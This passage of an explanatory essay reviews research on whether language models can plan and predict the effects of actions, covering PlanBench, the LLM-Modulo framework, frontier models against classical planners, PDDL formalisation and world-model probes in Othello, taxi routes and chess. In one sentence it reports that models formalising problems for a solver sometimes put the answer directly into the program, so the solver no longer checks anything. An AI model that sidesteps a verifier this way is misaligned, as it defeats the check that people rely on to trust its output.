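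The main evidence from Kambhampati's group came from PlanBench, a set of tasks based on the domains of the International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, in which the planner restacks blocks one at a time. GPT-4 solved about 30% of these tasks. To distinguish planning from retrieval, the researchers changed the names of the actions and objects, which makes no difference to a classical planner. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports that Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 Blocksworld tasks from a plain description, but none of 600 in a version with misleading names.

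They also denied that a model could fix its plans by checking them. In an earlier experiment by the same group, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. It was no better at verifying colourings than at producing them, and criticising its own answers made its results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and went on to a wrong one. However, GPT-4 was a reliable monitor in the Modular Agentic Planner, where it only had to apply a few explicit rules to one move at a time.

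Kambhampati and colleagues attribute successes such as ReAct's on ALFWorld to tasks in which the system pursues a single subgoal or can recover from any mistake. A household robot can close a drawer it opened by mistake, but in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a box pushed into a corner may be stuck there for good.

### A model that proposes and critics that check

The position had a constructive side. A model that often suggests good plans is useful if something reliable rejects the bad ones, and Kambhampati and colleagues built a framework, LLM-Modulo, around this division of work:

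1. **Specification.** The user describes the problem, and the model helps fill in missing details. Once for each domain, an expert uses the model to draft a description of the actions, then corrects and approves it.
2. **Proposal.** The model writes a candidate plan.
3. **Translation.** The model converts the plan into whatever format each critic needs, such as a timeline.
4. **Criticism.** Hard critics check correctness. For PDDL tasks, this can be VAL, a program that applies the actions one by one and tests every precondition and the goal. Soft critics assess matters such as style, and may themselves be language models.
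5. **Decision.** If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system returns it.
6. **Feedback.** Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The feedback may be a simple "no", a list of every error or a suggested repair.

In the van example, if the model proposes driving before loading, VAL reports that loading requires the van to be at the depot, and the next prompt includes that error. No person takes part in these rounds, because Kambhampati and colleagues wanted to prevent anyone who knows the answer from steering the model towards it with hints.

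The hard critics alone make the system sound, but they cannot make it complete, because they can only check plans that the model proposes. However, the framework can handle problems that are hard to express in PDDL. For a travel-planning benchmark, the researchers wrote separate critics for requirements such as the budget and a varied choice of attractions. The best earlier prompting methods had solved only 0.7% of these problems with GPT-3.5, and up to ten rounds of criticism raised performance about sixfold.

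### What a retry is worth

If a model's plan is right 30% of the time, a sound verifier checks each one and the tries are independent, the chance of a valid plan within ten tries is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%.$$

So a poor planner can become a good system if it has a perfect verifier. Now suppose the verifier accepts every right plan but also passes one wrong plan in ten. The share of accepted plans that are right is

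$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 81\%.$$

More tries cannot raise the share of accepted plans that are correct, because the system stops at the first plan the verifier accepts. It will return a plan within ten tries 99% of the time, and about one in five of those plans will be wrong. With the same verifier and a weaker proposer, only 5% of whose proposals are right, the share of accepted plans that are correct falls to about 34%.

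Real tries aren't independent. With feedback from VAL, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks within 15 rounds, whereas 15 independent tries, each with a 30% chance of success, would solve 99.5%. The shortfall was larger on the version with misleading names. GPT-4 solved 4.3% of those tasks in one attempt with an example in the prompt, so 15 independent tries would have solved about 48%. With VAL's feedback, which should be more useful than a blind retry, it solved roughly 10%.

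One likely reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. If a model solves half the tasks 60% of the time and the other half never, its average success rate is 30%, but it can't solve more than half the tasks however many times it tries. A retry prompt that contains the failed plan may also lead the model to repeat the mistake. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest varying the prompts so that the model proposes different kinds of plan, which helps only if the model is able to produce a valid one.

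### Frontier models against classical planners

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, which evaluated OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, called progress on PlanBench until then surprisingly slow. Later reasoning models did far better on much harder tasks. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight competition domains. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench.

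Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. VAL checked every plan. Three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The strongest was Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 planning competition.

The researchers also replaced every name with a random string to test whether the models depended on familiar words. This change does not affect the classical planners' results.

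| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting floor patterns) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
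| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total (360)** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20 with normal names and none with random ones. The improvement since 2024 is therefore very large. The more important result is that Gemini did only slightly worse with random names, because Kambhampati's group had used this kind of test to argue that GPT-4 was only retrieving plans.

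Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu is less important. The lead is 11 tasks, with one attempt per task, and another run might reverse it. It also depends on the mix of domains. If the best planner were chosen for each domain, the three classical planners together would solve 253 tasks, and Gemini and Scorpion Maidu together would solve 279 (both figures are sums from the published results). The two kinds of planner fail in different domains, so a system with access to both could do better than either.

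Random names did not always disguise the domains. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, for instance by noticing that something pushes objects around a grid. It never identified the other four. With random names, it solved a net seven fewer tasks in each group. If its success had depended on remembering the recognised domains, its results should have held up better there. Some of its skill in those domains may still come from similar problems in the training data, but recognition can't explain its results in the other four.

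Corrêa and colleagues note that the models excel in domains where the same actions recur in a pattern, such as Childsnack and Spanner. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This method works for any number of blocks and needs no search. It can produce unnecessarily long plans, but the test accepted any valid plan. In Sokoban, where a careless push can make the puzzle impossible, Gemini did worse than the classical planner. Floortile is a partial exception, because a robot there can also paint itself into a corner, yet Gemini still did slightly better than the planner with normal names.

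Classical planners run on one processor core and typically solve a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Classical planners also keep a clear advantage when a task requires the shortest possible plan.

A high score does not guarantee a valid plan. Gemini failed on 115 tasks, almost a third. Corrêa and colleagues could discard invalid plans because VAL identified them, but someone using the model alone would have received them in the same format as the valid ones. A sound planner, by contrast, returns no plan when it fails.

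### What a separate planner still adds

The frontier comparison supplied the task in PDDL, but users normally describe what they want in ordinary language. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the PDDL. The model first turns the request into a structured list of objects, goals and constraints, then into PDDL, which a classical planner tries to solve. If something goes wrong, an orchestrator (another call to a language model) reads the error logs and either chooses a specialised prompt to repair the syntax, the timing or a missing constraint, or writes a new prompt. After at most four rounds, a model translates the plan back into ordinary language.

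The benefit depends heavily on the model. On four PlanBench domains, the average success rate was:

| Model | Model alone | With PDDL agents and planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 91.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 74.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 97.6% | 97.8% |

Gemini-3-flash had almost nothing left to gain. The GPT-5.4 result shows that the benefit isn't limited to small models, although, oddly, GPT-5.4 on its own did much worse than GPT-5-mini. This may be due to the settings, such as how much reasoning the model wrote, rather than its ability.

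The extra machinery can also lower scores. On long Sokoban corridors, it raised GPT-5-mini's score from about 13% to 34% but lowered Gemini-2.5-flash's from 78% to 20% and Gemini-3-flash's from 76% to 68%. On scheduling and travel problems, which depend more on satisfying constraints than on ordering actions, it helped GPT-5-mini but made little difference to GPT-5.4 or Gemini-3-flash. La Malfa and colleagues also found that some of the reference answers were ambiguous.

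They used GPT-5-mini to check whether each plan matched the reference answer, so their scores depended on an imperfect verifier like the one in the arithmetic above. When they graded the same GPT-5.4 outputs three times, the success rate on one benchmark varied by 12 percentage points. Variation that large makes small differences meaningless, but it can't account for a rise from 28% to 97%.

A classical planner guarantees only that the plan solves the task in the PDDL file. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery task in which the model lists the truck, the package and the destination correctly but leaves out a connection between two locations. The planner finds no solution, and this failure helps the system locate the missing fact. Adding a road that doesn't exist is more dangerous, because the planner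 returns a plan and VAL approves it, but the truck cannot make the trip.

Jiang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write PDDL for the planner Fast Downward. They report 87.3% success on PlanBench's disguised Blocksworld tasks, compared with 6.2% for GPT-5.2 and 82.0% for GLM-5 when those models planned directly. They warn that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because only their system had a planner. They define "planner success" as the share of readable specifications that the planner can solve, but a solvable specification may describe the wrong task. On their own benchmark, a stricter measure that compares the resulting plans with reference plans gave 81.2%. Most of the improvement on that benchmark came from training, since repairs guided by the planner's errors raised the share of solvable specifications only from 80.1% to 80.7%.

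Describing a problem should be easier than solving it. With $n$ variables that can each take $d$ values, a description grows roughly as $n + d$, while a search may have to consider $d^n$ combinations. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) finds that reasoning models often write much less when they formalise a problem for a solver than when they solve it themselves. But when formalising, they sometimes try to solve the problem anyway and put the answer directly into the program, so the solver no longer checks anything.

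A model can also write the planner. In GenePlan, GPT-4o writes Python programs meant to solve any task in a given domain. A validator checks their plans on training tasks, and the system keeps the programs with the shortest plans and has the model combine and modify them. Murray and colleagues report an average cost of $1.82 per domain, and the finished program takes about half a second per task. GenePlan's plans scored 0.91 for quality, close to the 0.93 of the best classical planners. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) recommends this general approach because engineers can verify a program once and then run it with little computation. The approach suits a warehouse that solves similar tasks every day much better than an assistant that gets a different request each time.

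### What remains of the objection

"LLMs can't plan" is no longer true as a general statement. Corrêa and colleagues found that newer models can plan even when the names in a problem are changed, which had badly hurt GPT-4's performance. A critic can still ask how the newer models do it, and Kambhampati's group has offered an explanation.

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning models move the verifier from run time into training. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems uses the same cycle of proposals and external checks as LLM-Modulo, and the trained model then proposes correct answers more often without calling the verifier. On this account, the success of reasoning models partly vindicates LLM-Modulo, since their training depended on external checks.

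The explanation is plausible, but accepting it means giving up much of the original claim. A model that has learned from a verifier's judgments and now produces valid plans for new tasks described with meaningless names can plan in the sense that matters to an engineer. *Reasoning Models and Planning*, a podcast interview with Kambhampati, discusses whether the model does so by reasoning or by adapting stored cases. That question remains open, and it is hard to settle because developers don't publish all their training data.

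Kambhampati's group accepts that written reasoning improves the answers, but denies that it can be treated as a faithful record of how the model reached them, since training typically rewards the final answer and not the steps. The same caution applies to the evidence about disguised domains. When Gemini wrote that a puzzle was Sokoban, it had probably recognised the puzzle, but the fact that it did not mention Rovers is weaker evidence that it failed to recognise that domain.

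The argument from fixed computation has held up less well. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a system that takes constant time to produce each token cannot be reasoning properly. Their example was deciding whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. No procedure is guaranteed to settle every such question, yet a model that answers with a single "yes" or "no" takes the same time on each. Andreas had made a similar point about transformers and open-ended search.

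The limit still applies to each token, but a reasoning model can vary how many tokens it writes before it answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more tokens on the tasks with random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Its total computation can therefore grow with the difficulty of a task, up to the token limit, much as a classical planner can search until its 30 minutes run out. Kambhampati and colleagues caution against treating the length of the text as a measure of effort, and more text doesn't always help. *SafeInferCom* (2026), a paper on robot planning, notes that a model may find a valid plan while reasoning and then lose it by continuing.

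*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) separates two abilities that a single success rate combines. One is reasoning about individual steps, such as whether an action is possible and what state it leads to. The other is reasoning about the whole space of states, such as whether the goal is still reachable. GPT-4's failures in the Modular Agentic Planner were mostly of the second kind, and Gemini's weakness in Sokoban may be too. The paper describes the effect of larger models and longer reasoning on planning as uncertain. Given the frontier comparison, that seems too cautious about success rates on satisficing tasks (those that accept any valid plan), but it is reasonable about which ability has improved.

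Even models that plan well need an external check, because training makes valid plans more probable without ruling out invalid ones. When a sound verifier is available, running it takes very little compute compared with running the model. Adding it to a model that is right two-thirds of the time produces a system that either returns a valid plan or reports failure.

Such verifiers are rare outside formal benchmarks. A coding agent has its test suite, but some wrong programs pass their tests, so a fix that passes every test may still be one of the wrong answers in the 81% calculation. An agent that books travel or handles objects in a kitchen usually has no file of preconditions and effects, so the model or another part of the system has to predict what each action will do.

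## Whether the model can predict what actions do

When no file lists what an action does, an agent can find out by trying it, but that is a bad idea if the action deletes a customer's records. Predicting the result first is safer.

The part of a system that makes these predictions is its world model, but researchers also use the term for video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition from reinforcement learning, which fits the question here. A world model in this sense is an approximation $\hat P(s' \mid s, a)$ of the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A representation of the current state alone does not meet this definition. For example, the grid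 maps that researchers decoded in the maze experiments show roughly where things are, but not what happens to an agent that walks into a wall.

### The case against text prediction

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design for autonomous agents in which prediction has a module of its own. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model $W$ predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module $C$ scores those states. The actor looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost:

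$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(\hat s_t), \qquad \hat s_{t+1} = W(\hat s_t, a_t).$$

Every decision in this design depends on $W$, but a language model has no component with that function. It is trained to predict the next word, so it learns what actions do only as far as this helps it predict words. We should expect gaps in what it learns, because writers leave out consequences that every reader already knows, and they usually report what happened after the action someone took, not what the alternatives would have led to. LeCun has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence.

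*Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) similarly argues from cognitive science that intelligence starts with the capacity to model a changing world, infer the likely effects of actions and choose accordingly. Mice do this without language and with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. Children do it before they can speak, and language later makes the ability far more flexible. Developers of language models work in the opposite order, starting with a simple mechanism for learning patterns and hoping that world models will emerge from it.

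Tenenbaum is therefore not surprised that the results are uneven. GPT-5.2 answered every question correctly on the AIME, a very hard contest for American high-school students, but scored below 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. Neither contest, however, tests whether a model can predict the effects of actions. Tenenbaum also thinks scaling up language models is a bet worth making, at least for those who can afford it.

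The objection succeeds only if acting well requires a world model and text prediction fails to provide a good one. The evidence for these two claims is very different.

### Why competence requires a world model

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that, under certain assumptions, intelligent behaviour requires a world model. Their theorem contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that an agent needs only loops of perception and action.

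The paper assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then be holding a cup at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

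Finally, the agent must be competent. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem places no conditions on how the agent works or how it was trained. It states that the agent's choices determine an estimate of every transition probability $P = P(s' \mid s,a)$, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

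For example, if $P$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and at most about 0.024 for one that can handle goals of depth 1,001.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, explains the construction more plainly. Suppose that a robot opens a stiff door on 70% of its attempts, and that an observer wants to recover this number from the robot's choices alone. (The door and its numbers are invented.) The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

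- press the left button, then try the door ten times and have it open at most $k$ times, or
- press the right button, then try the door ten times and have it open more than $k$ times.

The robot cannot affect the chance that the door opens, so its only real decision is which button to press. If $k$ is 6, the right button is better, because the door opens more than six times with a probability of 65%. If $k$ is 7, the left button is better, with a 62% chance of success. The robot's switch from right to left shows that the typical number of openings is seven out of ten, which gives an estimate of 0.7. Even a robot whose success rate may fall 20% short of the best possible has to choose this way, because the less likely alternative would fall further short. More attempts give a finer estimate but require a deeper goal, which is why depth appears in the bound. The observer can repeat the procedure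 for every state, action and outcome.

The result requires an agent that can plan over several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that one can recover nothing useful about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action. Cifuentes extended the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. He also showed that a smaller family of goals is enough.

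The theorem supports the first half of LeCun's and Tenenbaum's objection, that an agent without an accurate model of its environment must fail at some long-horizon goals, whatever its design. The theorem gives much less evidence about whether language models have such a model, because nobody has shown that they meet its competence condition. Models that retrace their steps in partly hidden mazes probably don't.

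The result also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes irreversible actions such as deleting the only copy of a file. The bound is also weak for rare events, so an agent could meet the competence condition while ignoring a rare disaster. With $\delta$ at 0.1 and depth 101, the error bound for an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself.

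In the theorem, "contain" means that an observer who can query the agent about enough goals can calculate the transition probabilities. The agent doesn't have to store them in any recognisable form or consult them when it acts. In an agentic system, the "agent" also includes the harness and any planner it calls, so the information may come from a planning program rather than the language model.

### What a network learns from game transcripts

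Researchers often use board games to test whether sequence prediction produces a world model, because the rules of the game are the correct world model. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on transcripts of Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opponent's discs. The transcripts listed only the moves, but the researchers could use probes to read the state of the board from the network's activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit it.

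These experiments are good evidence that a network can learn to track a hidden state and use it by predicting sequences. To keep the board up to date, the network must also apply something like the rules for flipping discs, but it may apply them unevenly. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, note that later studies also found that the board state plays a causal role, while another analysis of the same Othello network described its world model as fragmented.

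A common test is to count how often a network's predicted next move is legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, explain why this can be misleading. For example, suppose a lift in a ten-storey building starts on the ground floor and can go up or down one floor at a time. Both moves are possible on eight of the ten floors, so a network that did not track the lift's position would still predict a legal move most of the time.

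The lift is a deterministic finite automaton, meaning a system with a finite number of states in which each move leads to exactly one next state. According to a classic result, the Myhill-Nerode theorem, any two distinct states of such a system (in its smallest form) differ in which sequences of moves they allow. Vafa and colleagues use this to derive two tests:

- **Compression.** Sequences that reach the same state should allow the same continuations. UU and UUUD both take the lift to the third floor. If the network accepts DD after one but not after the other, it has failed to recognise that they lead to the same place.
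- **Distinction.** Sequences that reach different states should allow different continuations. UUU leads to the fourth floor and UUUU to the fifth. Either move is possible next from both floors, and so are many longer sequences, but DDDD is possible only from the fifth. A network that accepts DDDD after both sequences has confused the two floors.

The network "accepts" a sequence if it gives every move a probability above a threshold, usually 1%. For the distinction test, recall is the share of true differences between two states that the network detects.

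### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers they had trained on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "east" or "north". The training data did not include the true map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on the shortest routes under varying traffic conditions, and a third on random walks through the city.

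For the detour test, the researchers let each network choose its turns but sometimes replaced its choice with a random legal turn. A valid route to the destination always remained.

| | Shortest routes | Routes with varying traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
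| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid trips, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid trips, 50% chance | 0% | 0% | 97% |

All three networks do very well on the usual measures. The first found the shortest route for 97% of the trips it had not trained on. Yet it usually failed to recognise that two routes had led to the same place, and it could not cope with detours. When each turn had a 1% chance of being a detour, about a third of trips failed. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so by a rough calculation only about a third of trips would have included any detour. This suggests that a single wrong turn was often enough to make a trip fail.

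The researchers also drew a map from the routes that the random-walk network generated. The map had streets with impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one, which ruled out the explanation that the network had learned the real map but made occasional errors.

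A network trained on shortest routes could fail the distinction test even if it represents the map correctly. Its training data contains no legal but pointless turns, so it may give such turns a low probability. This doesn't explain its failures on the detours, where any valid route to the destination would have counted as a success.

The random-walk network's map was incoherent and the network failed the compression test half the time, yet it handled frequent detours almost perfectly. Its success rate dropped to 74% only when the chance of a detour reached 75% per turn. So not every inconsistency in a world model affects behaviour. The kind of training data seems to matter more than the amount. The network trained on 31 million routes with varying traffic was as large as the random-walk network, but it handled detours worse than the small network trained on 2.9 million routes. Random walks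 include what happens after bad turns as well as good ones. The same pattern appeared in Othello, where a network trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced detours, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

### Forcing an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity searched for failures more aggressively. They trained 24 small transformers on chess games, using six datasets and four training methods, and then had an adversary play white against each one. The adversary may make only legal moves, and it wins if the network replies with an illegal one. A network is "sound" if no legal sequence of moves can lead it to do so, which means a single failure disproves soundness.

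The strongest attack is an extreme test, in which the adversary can read the network's probabilities and picks the legal move that makes an illegal reply most probable. None of the 24 networks was sound. On ordinary test games, those trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. But one of these, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 97% of games against the strongest attack. It also did so in 67% of games when white played random legal moves, which is not an extreme test.

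The most robust networks were trained on 16 million human games. The attack succeeded against those trained with plain next-token prediction, the best-known method, in about 39% of games that began with openings from the training data. It succeeded in 86% of games that began with 30 random moves by each side. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that these networks seem sound because their moves tend to bring the game back towards familiar positions. Many networks also became very unreliable once a game was longer than any in their training data, though the rules of chess don't depend on the length of the game.

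The chess experiments gave much less evidence than the Othello studies that networks use the board states that probes can read. In one attack, white chose moves that made the probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. The attack worked poorly, and when it did make a network trained on a large dataset play an illegal move, the board decoded by the probe usually showed that the move was illegal. However, the chess probes read only the network's last layer, so earlier layers may still have used information about the board.

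These networks were all small and trained only on routes or games. Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models, using puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer, but its compression score was only 0.21, meaning that it often treated two sets of clues differently even when they allowed the same arrangements. They tested no reasoning models, and newer models may well do better.

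### Language models as simulators

Another way to test whether a language model can predict the effects of actions is to ask it. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models the history of an interaction and the next action, and asked for the environment's response. They used five text environments: a household game (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (SciWorld), a text adventure (TextWorld), a shopping site (WebShop) and a collection of software tools (StableToolBench). A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the true response exactly.

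| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 18% | 49% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 59% | 57% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

Claude was the best of the prompted models in most of these tests. Its results show that a general language model already has useful knowledge about what actions do. Exact matching probably understates this knowledge, because it counts a correct prediction in different words as an error. The three examples may have taught the model the environment's phrasing as much as its rules. A much smaller model, trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions, made almost perfect predictions in the two most rule-governed environments.

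The training data recorded actions and their results, which ordinary text mostly lacks. The near-perfect scores also depended on a complete description of the starting state, including things the agent could not see, such as the contents of closed drawers. An agent that had to predict what it would find in a drawer would not have that description.

Accuracy on single steps does not guarantee that a long simulation stays realistic. To test whether it does, the researchers let agents complete whole tasks inside the simulation, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when working directly in the real environment. With the Qwen simulator, this ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 on the shopping site, where the simulator could not predict what the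 search engine would return. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The simulator's reliability also depended on how the agent behaved. In SciWorld, a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's interactions worked poorly for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, with a ratio of 0.49. Training on the same number of interactions from four different agents raised it to 0.81. GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeds at these tasks, so this ratio is based on few successes, but the finding agrees with the taxi and chess results. A predictor trained on competent behaviour learns less about what happens after a mistake, which is what an agent about to make one needs to predict.

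Even an imperfect simulator can be useful before an irreversible step. On the shopping site, where an agent cannot undo a purchase, Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and buy only if the simulator predicted success. With up to four such checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 61% to 65%, and GPT-4-turbo's from 18% to 27%. Allowing up to 50 checks reduced both gains. The researchers think repeated checks changed the context and pushed the agents into less familiar behaviour.

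### Keeping a world consistent

Each simulation in these tests involved one agent and one task. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model simulate a whole world with several characters. In its example, a courier has to carry a card to a gate, where a guard uses it to open the gate. If the model records that the gate is open and leaves out the handover, the final state looks right but the events leading to it make no sense.

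In the maintenance test, the model reads a story in instalments and uses tools to update the world. A program stores the state and rejects malformed changes, but it does not add missing events. One score measures the share of required events and structures that the model produced. The other measures the share of required relations between events that held, such as cause, order and overlap in time. The eight models scored between 69% and 81% on events and structures, and between 51% and 74% on relations.

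The models struggled most with causal relations. When the researchers supplied all the objects and abilities in the world, the models satisfied 68% of the causal requirements on average. When the models got only a map and had to build everything else themselves, this fell to 36%. Another language model judged which recorded events matched the story, so some of the errors may be the judge's.

In the other test, models made predictions, which a program compared field by field with how the world actually changed. When the prompt spelled out the rules and the model received no feedback, scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. When the prompt described the rules only in general terms, every model scored 0.15 or less. Chen and colleagues conclude that models rely on explicit rules rather than a real understanding of how the world works, but this is too strong, because a general description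 may not contain the exact values that a correct answer requires. The models could often still tell which rules would apply, and feedback after each action raised their scores to between 0.16 and 0.53.

More worryingly, scores fell as the models predicted further ahead, from 0.68 for the earliest predictions to 0.44 for the latest, even with explicit rules. No model scored above 0.23 when asked to predict the state of the world 48 time units ahead. Half of the models were "Flash" versions, which developers generally make smaller and cheaper, so the strongest models may do better. But for the models tested, checking the real state after each action was much more reliable than predicting the results of a long sequence of actions.

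### World models outside the language model

If a language model predicts badly over long periods, an engineer can give that job to another part of the system, such as a world model written as program code. Code applies the same rule on the thousandth step as on the first, and it can store the position of every object exactly. Chen and colleagues describe several recent systems in which a language model proposes changes and a program applies them to the stored state. The program prevents the state from changing by mistake between steps, but it cannot correct a wrong rule.

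Tenenbaum wants the language model to write some of this code. In his group's approach, it translates a description into a probabilistic program, which represents uncertainty by generating a range of possible worlds. Suppose someone describes a table with tall stacks of red blocks near the centre and short, mixed stacks at the edge, then asks which colour is more likely to fall if the table is bumped. The language model turns the description into code that generates the scene, with vague details such as the height of a "tall" stack chosen at random. A simple physics engine simulates the bump in several versions of the scene, and the answer is an average of the results. The language model only has to translate the description and question into code, so it can be fairly small.

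The program's answers came close to those of human participants. Tenenbaum compares this with a January 2025 study in which models that process images and text did poorly on simpler questions about block towers. The comparison is only suggestive, because those models are now old and worked from pictures. Matching people's answers is also different from being accurate, since people misjudge physics. Researchers supplied the physics engine for the block experiments, and Tenenbaum acknowledges that people wrote at least part of the code in every domain where the approach predicts human judgments well.

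A newer prototype from Tenenbaum's group builds a small model for each question. To judge a canoeist's strength from race results, it writes a program that relates strength and effort to winning. If told that one athlete slept badly, it adds a variable for tiredness. Its judgments are closer to people's than those of a language model alone, though Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary. The design may be more practical than a complete model of the world, because each program includes only what the question needs. But it relies on the language model to choose the right variables, and the program cannot make up for one that the language model omits.

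Code works best where people can state the rules. For cloth, crowds or a cluttered kitchen, it may be easier to learn a world model from recordings. Video models generate what a camera would see next, and some let a player move around in the generated scene. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers have mostly evaluated these models on how realistic their output looks over short periods, and the generated worlds can become inconsistent as the interaction gets longer. For example, a player who leaves a locked gate may return to find it open, although nobody has brought the card.

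Latent world models, such as LeCun's design, predict an abstract summary of the next state instead of an image. This lets the model ignore details that don't affect the decision, such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree that a car is about to pass. However, the summary may also leave out something that matters, and engineers cannot inspect it as easily as code or video. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with explicit world models have performed well on many tasks, but accurate models of real systems are very hard to learn, and errors in the model limit the agent.

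Sometimes an engineer can avoid prediction by copying the environment. A coding agent can run a risky command on a copy of the project, look at the result and delete the copy. Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model works very well here. It doesn't help an agent that has to send an email or pick up a glass, because the agent cannot copy the person who will read the email or the glass it might drop.

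## Whether the model's words are about anything

An agent that has to pick up a glass needs the word "glass" to lead it to the right object. A language model learns that word from other words. Critics argue that such a system has no connection to the things it writes about except the one its readers supply. Philosophers and AI researchers call the missing connection grounding. If the critics are right, the same doubt applies to the beliefs and goals that Andreas finds in language models, because a belief has to be about something.

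### A dictionary and an octopus

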